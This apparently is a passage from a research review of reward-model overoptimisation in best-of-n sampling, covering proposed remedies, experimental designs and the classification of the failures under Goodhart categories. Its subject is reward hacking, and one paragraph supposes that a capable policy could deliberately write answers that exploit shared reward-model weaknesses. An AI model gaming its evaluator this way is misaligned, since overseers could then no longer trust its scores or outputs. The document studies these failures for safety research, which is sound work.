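*RRM* adds training pairs that contain answers to other prompts. If the prompt asks for a bread recipe, a short recipe is labeled better than a long, well-formatted answer about tax, and two answers about other subjects are labeled a tie, regardless of length or formatting. Length and formatting then no longer reliably predict the label. The method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. But the new pairs also train the reward model to detect whether an answer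 is on topic, so the improvement may not come from weaker biases. *RRM* reports best-of-n results at only two values of n, so it can't show a downturn or its removal.

Searching for a reward model's failures can catch biases that nobody has listed in advance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* adds such failures to its training data and reports better results when a language model is trained against the improved reward model. This evidence also comes from reinforcement learning.

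None of these studies shows a best-of-n downturn disappearing after a feature preference is removed. The closest result is the small rise in accuracy that Fein and colleagues found at n = 64 after weakening length preferences.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A third possibility is that reward models make errors on responses unlike those in their training data, whatever features those responses have. Yu and colleagues tested this by penalising unfamiliar responses. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers to school maths problems. The network predicts well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for unusual ones, so they used its prediction error to measure unfamiliarity. They then subtracted a weighted version of this error from the reward model's score.

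The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty shrank the best-of-n fall from about 8 points to 1.5. The peak also rose, so the penalty did more than weaken the selection. The GSM8K result is the clearest case of an intervention nearly removing a best-of-n fall on questions with checkable answers. The penalty removed about half of the fall on BigBench-Hard and less than a third on MATH-500.

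It is less clear what the penalty corrected. Yu and colleagues trained the small network on the base policy's answers, as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. An answer may be unusual for the base policy but similar to the reward model's training data, or the other way round, so the penalty doesn't directly measure whether a response lies outside the range of that data.

Answer format is another possible explanation. The prompts asked for the final answer in a set format, and the penalty favoured answers that complied. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored this instruction first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues point out that on easy problems most answers contain the right number but not all follow the format, so filtering out those that don't helps by itself. The reward model's fault at large n may have been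 a bias towards wordy answers that skipped the required format. Discarding all badly formatted answers before selection would test this.

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty did better alone than combined with the reward model. Part of the improvement on these benchmarks came from replacing a poor ranking with a better one, so we can infer little from it about which of the reward model's errors caused the fall.

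Yu and colleagues also measured unfamiliarity using an untrained, random network instead of the reward model's representation. With the same penalty weight, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original penalty and 71.2% for no penalty in that experiment. This suggests that the unfamiliarity that matters is in features the reward model has learned to represent, though a random network may just be worse at detecting unusual answers.

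A theorem supports the method in a simplified case where the reward model is right about familiar features and wrong about unfamiliar ones, and all features are normally distributed. In that case, the gold reward of ordinary best-of-n is a fixed fraction of the best attainable, so it never falls as n grows. The theorem therefore shows that the penalty can close the gap to the best attainable reward, but not that it can prevent a fall.

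### Hiding the question from the reward model

Gui and colleagues changed only the reward model's input. They kept the same 256 answers to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems, so any change in the curve had to come from the scoring. In the tests described earlier, they gave the Tulu reward model the answers alone or with a placeholder for the question. They also paired each answer with the wrong question, and they repeated all the tests with a Skywork model.

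| Reward model and input | Correct–incorrect pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of top 1% minus average | Best n | Fall by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Tulu, answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Tulu, placeholder | 69.8% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Tulu, wrong question | 61.3% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points |
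| Skywork, question and answer | 81.2% | +8.4 points | 256 | None |
| Skywork, answer only | 79.9% | +10.1 points | 256 | None |
| Skywork, placeholder | 79.2% | +8.9 points | 256 | None |
| Skywork, wrong question | 63.9% | +0.5 points | 8 | 2.3 points |

Only the fall for Tulu with answers alone is too large to be due to chance. That test also changed the layout of the input, which probably contributed to the fall. The same change of input produced no clear fall on GSM8K.

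Giving Tulu the wrong question lowered its pairwise accuracy almost as much as giving it no question, but gold reward didn't clearly fall with the wrong question. A less accurate reward model therefore doesn't necessarily make gold reward fall. When Tulu scored the answers without a question, the top 1% of its ranking became less accurate than the average answer.

The experiment doesn't show what kind of error the changed input caused. An unfamiliar layout could make the scores of wrong answers more erratic, or make the reward model give higher scores to wrong answers with a particular feature.

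### An experiment that would separate the causes

The fixed pool of answers in Gui and colleagues' design is a good starting point for an experiment. The experimenters would need a reward model with public training data, so that they could retrain it, and a task with checkable answers on which that model produces a downturn. With 1,000 problems and 10,000 answers to each, they could trace the curve to n = 1,000 with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. They would choose the peak on half of the problems and measure the fall on the other half, so that they would not mistake a chance peak for a downturn.

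Researchers could test for independent noise without retraining. For each problem, they would measure how far each answer's score is from the average for its group, either correct or wrong answers. They would then shuffle these deviations at random among all the answers to the problem and select again. This keeps the overall distribution of errors the same but removes their dependence on correctness. If accuracy still falls, independent noise with that distribution is enough to cause a fall. If it doesn't, the original fall depended on a link between error and quality. They should repeat the test on several score scales, because stretching the top of a scale can create a heavy tail without changing which answers are selected.

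The next step would be to retrain the reward model many times and take the median of the scores, which a single huge error can't move much. To show where the error arises, the retraining would change one source of variation at a time, starting with the random seed, then a fresh draw of noisy labels, a different sample of comparisons and finally a different pretrained model.

To test a feature such as length, researchers would estimate its effect on the score using the double rewrites from *RATE*, applied to answers near the top of the ranking. They would subtract that effect and select again from the same pool. As a control, they would instead subtract the effect of an unrelated feature, scaled up until it changed as many winners as the length correction did. If both corrections flattened the curve equally, the result would not be evidence that length in particular makes gold reward fall.

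Adding a bias is as useful a test as removing one. Zhang and colleagues created a preference for bold text with a few hundred training pairs, and the same method could give a chosen preference to a reward model that shows no fall in gold reward. If gold reward then fell, this would show that the preference is enough to cause the fall.

| Cause of the fall | After reassigning errors at random | After combining many training runs | After removing the feature preference |
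|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed noise independent of quality | Fall remains | Fall shrinks if the noise differs between runs | Fall remains |
| More erratic scores for worse answers, with no common feature | Fall disappears | Fall shrinks if the errors differ between runs | Fall remains |
| Preference for a harmful feature | Fall disappears unless the errors are also heavy-tailed | Fall remains if the runs share the preference | Fall disappears |

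Several causes may act together, in which case each change would remove part of the fall.

Explanations and advice have no answer key, so people would have to compare the answer selected at the peak with the one selected at the largest n, without knowing which was which. With 1,000 such comparisons for the original reward model and 1,000 for the corrected one, the margin of error on each win rate would be about three percentage points.

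## Whether the failure counts as regressional Goodhart

Researchers can agree on how gold reward changes with n and still disagree about which kind of Goodhart failure the curve shows. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in gold reward while it is still rising to regressional Goodhart, and its later fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed error implies that the fall could be regressional too. The label matters in practice only if a developer can use it to predict which remedy will work.

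### What the fitted coefficients can show

Gao and colleagues base their interpretation on the formula they fitted to gold reward, d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. They treat proxy reward as roughly proportional to d and count the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional. They attribute β mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and they think β falls as reward models get larger because larger models are more robust.

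However, a straight line was a poor fit for the proxy rewards they measured, and they found no satisfactory alternative. The gap between the slopes therefore has no exact value.

A bias can also lower α. In the earlier straight-line model, suppose each unit of a feature adds one point to the proxy reward and takes half a point off the gold reward. As n grows, the gold reward rises by 0.35 points for every 1.41 points of proxy reward, compared with 0.71 if the feature were harmless. This harm therefore accounts for a third of the gap between proxy and gold reward, but on Gao and colleagues' reading the whole gap would count as regressional.

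Independent heavy-tailed noise, by contrast, would add to β. The formula predicts an ever steeper fall, but this kind of noise only brings the gold reward back to the base policy's average, so its curve must eventually flatten. If the tails are only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, though, the flattening could begin beyond the 60,000 responses that Gao and colleagues tested, so the shape of the fall doesn't show whether such noise caused it.

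A reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly. One of the paper's authors replied that noise can be separated out if, as the paper assumes, it is independent of the gold reward and either normal or confined to a small range, but agreed that the rest is blurry.

It is also unclear how far best-of-n takes a reward model outside its training data. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on pairs of responses from the policy itself, and best-of-n selects only from responses by the same policy. The 90,000 training comparisons contained 180,000 responses, of which about 180 would rank in the top 0.1% for their prompts and about three in the top 1/60,000.

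*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation (estimating between known points) and extrapolation (estimating beyond them). Best-of-n at large n falls between the two because the selected responses come from a familiar distribution, but the reward model's training data contains very few responses like them.

### Whether independent error is a fair model

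Kwa and colleagues kept the usual model of regressional Goodhart, in which the error is independent, and changed only how common large errors are. If that model defines regressional Goodhart, the category includes a fall in gold reward caused by heavy-tailed errors.

One objection is that a learned reward model's errors are probably not independent of quality. A reward model may score ordinary answers accurately but misjudge answers that mislead the reader. Being misleading would both lower the quality of those answers and cause the large errors in their scores.

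Defining error as the difference between two scores is also a problem, because we can calculate that difference even when the scores are unrelated. In that case, the error is strongly correlated with the gold reward, because the gold reward is part of the subtraction.

Even an excellent reward model can violate independence. Suppose it gives every response the average gold reward of the responses it can't distinguish from that one. It will score the best responses too low and the worst too high, so its errors depend on gold reward. But the winner's average gold reward will equal its score.

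In the normal model with equal variances, halving every score removes the expected shortfall without changing which response is selected, since the order of the responses stays the same. The shortfall that Gao and colleagues call regressional therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores. No change of scale that preserves the order can remove a downturn in gold reward, so the downturn doesn't depend on scale.

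Error that is independent of quality can't make best-of-n worse on average than a single response, so independence is still a useful benchmark. On the programming task in Gui and colleagues' audit, some reward models lowered accuracy from the start. Those losses must involve error that depends on quality, so they don't fit even Kwa and colleagues' broader version of regressional Goodhart.

### Four cases under the original definitions

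Manheim and Garrabrant's verbal definition of regressional Goodhart, selecting for the difference between the proxy and the goal, covers heavy-tailed noise. But their simple model of it uses normal noise, and they treat some unexpected causes of error differently. If a measure has an additional cause that its user ignored, regressional Goodhart gets worse when that cause has the same distribution as the error the user assumed. When the distribution is different, they call the problem model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart. Someone who assumes normal noise and gets heavy-tailed noise would then have an extremal failure, so the paper can be cited for either classification.

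Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. One is model insufficiency, where a learned relationship is roughly right for ordinary cases but wrong for extreme ones. The other is a change in regime, where the true relationship itself differs in the extreme region. The table applies their definitions to four kinds of error from earlier sections.

| Kind of error | Does gold reward fall at large n? | Category |
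|---|---|---|
| Preference for a feature unrelated to quality | Not if the feature is normally distributed; yes if its tail is heavy enough | Regressional if normal; disputed if heavy-tailed |
| Preference for a feature that shares a cause with quality | Not if everything is normally distributed | Regressional |
| Preference for a feature that helps, then harms | Yes, though possibly at a very large n | Extremal |
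| Scores that vary more for worse responses | Yes, though possibly at a very large n | None fits exactly; extremal is closest |

Gao and colleagues classify the shared-cause case as causal Goodhart. Their example is the earlier one, in which informative answers are both longer and better. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this case is regressional, because causal Goodhart requires an intervention and best-of-n only selects among sampled answers.

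The longest of several answers tends to be an informative one. But padding a short answer doesn't make it more informative, so a developer who told the base policy to write more would risk causal Goodhart. The same flaw in a reward model can therefore belong to different categories depending on how the developer uses the model.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a close parallel to the feature that helps and then harms. Someone fits a simple curve because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range, and selection then moves outside that range, where those terms matter. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" from mostly short answers fails in the same way.

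Unequal spread is harder to classify. The regressional model has a single noise variance, so it doesn't allow for scores that are more erratic for bad answers. Unequal spread also doesn't require a learned rule to break down at the extremes, since the reward model may be just as erratic on ordinary answers. But in the earlier example, answers with fairly high scores were usually correct and those with extreme scores were usually wrong, so the relation between score and quality does change at the highest scores.

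An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has the same ambiguity. Its reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% spurious score.

| Output | Share of responses | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability correlate at 0.88 across the base policy's responses. Under best-of-n, average acceptability rises from 0.74 for a single response to 0.84 at n = 4, then falls to 0.47 at n = 100. The relation between reward and acceptability reverses at the highest rewards, which makes the failure extremal. But the figures would be the same whether output 3 got its high spurious score by accident or because of a feature that the reward model always rewards.

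Gui and colleagues' theorem implies that gold reward can rise and then fall only if the rank curve does too. If extremal Goodhart means only that the relation between proxy and gold reward changes at high scores, then every such downturn is extremal, even one caused by independent heavy-tailed noise, so calling it extremal describes the curve but doesn't explain it.

### Whether a fixed base policy can be adversarial

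Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from the developer's. In ordinary best-of-n sampling, the base policy doesn't see the scores, and selection doesn't change it. Cobbe and colleagues describe "adversarial solutions" that fool a verifier, but a large enough search can find them by chance, with no agent trying to produce them.

Gao and colleagues excluded adversarial Goodhart from their experiments because their models weren't capable of manipulating a reward model on purpose. They warned in 2022 that more capable models might do so, in which case the paper's formulas could stop working.

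Keeping the base policy fixed doesn't rule this out. A capable model could have learned during training that a reward model often chooses among its answers, and it could write a few of them to exploit weaknesses that reward models commonly share. Even if such answers were rare, best-of-n sampling would select them at large n. A base policy already trained against a similar reward model is a borderline case. It may write answers that reward models overrate because training reinforced them, without having any goal of its own.

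### Classifying failures by their outcome

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify Goodhart's law by its effects without addressing their cause. They keep only the options with the highest proxy scores and measure the correlation between proxy and goal among them. As selection gets stricter, they call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation approaches zero, strong if it becomes negative, and infinite if the average goal value falls without limit.

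When the error is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on the tails of their distributions. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold and the average goal stays constant. If the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the correlation becomes negative.

To see why, suppose that errors above any high level average one and a half times that level, and that we keep only answers that score at least 10. A wrong answer has a gold reward of 0, so it needs an error of at least 10, and the wrong answers we keep score 15 on average. A correct answer has a gold reward of 1, so it needs an error of at least 9, and the correct answers we keep score 14.5 on average. More correct answers than wrong ones pass the threshold, but the wrong ones that pass score higher on average.

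El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about selecting too narrowly when the goal has a maximum and the errors follow a power law. If proxy and goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% (roughly n = 2) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14% (roughly n = 7). These limits depend on both assumptions, so they don't apply to every reward model.

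The correlation between proxy and gold reward among top scorers can also be misleading. With normal noise it approaches zero, although the gold reward keeps rising without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law, but a developer who stopped optimizing when the correlation neared zero would miss further increases in gold reward.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) instead defines the categories by the average value of the goal. Independent heavy-tailed error, which the 2024 paper classified as strong, then counts as weak, because it brings the average back to its starting level but no lower.

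They also drop the assumption of independence, and find that dependence doesn't change the type of Goodhart effect when goal and error are both light-tailed. That can't hold for every form of dependence, because in the earlier straight-line model, where every variable is normal, a feature that the reward model strongly favours can make the gold reward fall from the start. When a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error are dependent, a heavier error tail doesn't always make the decline faster, and they give an example in which it makes the decline slower.

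Dependence between the error and the goal can also make the average goal fall without limit as selection gets stricter. This happens in a case El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct, where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a slightly heavier tail for worse options. The noise in Gui and colleagues' version had a larger variance for worse responses, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case shows that equal variance doesn't rule out this kind of failure. In best-of-n sampling, though, the gold reward can't fall below that of the worst response the base policy writes.

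### Remedies and what they depend on

For regressional Goodhart, which is supposed to be the easiest kind to correct, *Embedded Agency* recommends Bayes' rule. Here that means replacing each score with the average gold reward of responses that have that score. With normal noise, this shrinks all the scores towards the average and leaves their order unchanged, so the developer gets a more accurate estimate of quality but best-of-n returns the same response.

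With heavy-tailed noise, the correction does change the selection. In the earlier Student-t example, an answer that scores 2.5 is more likely to be correct than one that scores 45, so the corrected rule selects the lower-scoring answer. In the example of unequal spread, the rule selects the answer whose score is closest to 2.45. If the correction is accurate, extra responses can't lower the average gold reward, because a new response replaces the current choice only if its expected gold reward is higher.

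None of this requires the error to be random. The correction would also work for a bias toward long or confident responses, provided the developer knows how gold reward varies with score. To learn that, the developer needs gold labels for top-ranked responses, and finding one response in the top 0.1% takes about 1,000 draws. The relationship between score and gold reward may also differ from prompt to prompt.

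More training data should help whichever label is right, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but the returns diminish quickly. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the attainable gain from M comparisons grows roughly with the square root of ln M, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by only 40%. A larger reward model is another option, though Coste and colleagues note that this isn't always feasible, because reward models generally start from extensively pretrained language models.

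A cap on n doesn't depend on the label either. If gold reward peaks at n = 50, a developer can stop there without knowing why it falls. Choosing a cap without measuring the curve is harder. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with ln(pM), where p is the share of possible responses relevant to a prompt and M is the number of comparisons. For large n, this means increasing n in proportion to M. But the gain they can guarantee stops growing at a KL divergence of about ln(p√(2M)), which would put n in proportion to √M. With 300,000 comparisons, the two rules give values of n that differ by a factor of nearly 400, and a developer needs a value for p to use either one.

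As explained earlier, averaging reward models helps only if their errors differ between training runs. Describing the errors as noise and the failure as regressional Goodhart doesn't establish that they do, so the label alone isn't a reason to expect that combining reward models will help.

Repeated retraining is the remedy for which Gao and colleagues' labels make a definite prediction. Suppose a developer trains a policy by reinforcement learning in k rounds, collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model before each one. If each round covers an equal share of the total distance d, they predict a final gold reward of

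d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining adds βd log k and doesn't change the α term, so it should reduce the extremal part of the failure but not the regressional part. This follows from the assumptions that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. Applying the same reasoning to the best-of-n formula gives d(α − βd/k), so two rounds would halve the effective β. But ordinary best-of-n starts from the same base policy every time, so its distances don't add.

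In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining with reinforcement learning. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, using proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence for every method of combining preference data that they compared. Some overoptimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third round.

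Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. With the smaller proxies, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one alone. Even a reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons prevented the collapse, although it had no more data than the first round's model. The improvement must have come from which responses the comparisons covered, as the extremal explanation predicts. The result may not carry over to best-of-n, which reaches a KL divergence of only about 10 even at n = 60,000.

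For best-of-n, the equivalent would be to have people compare the responses the reward model ranks highest and add those comparisons to its training data. Whether this helps depends on whether the errors follow a pattern the reward model can learn. If most of the overrated answers are confident and wrong, a few hundred new labels might be enough to make the model reward confidence less. If the overrated answers have nothing in common, correcting the ones already found won't prevent others in the next sample, even if the failure counts as extremal.
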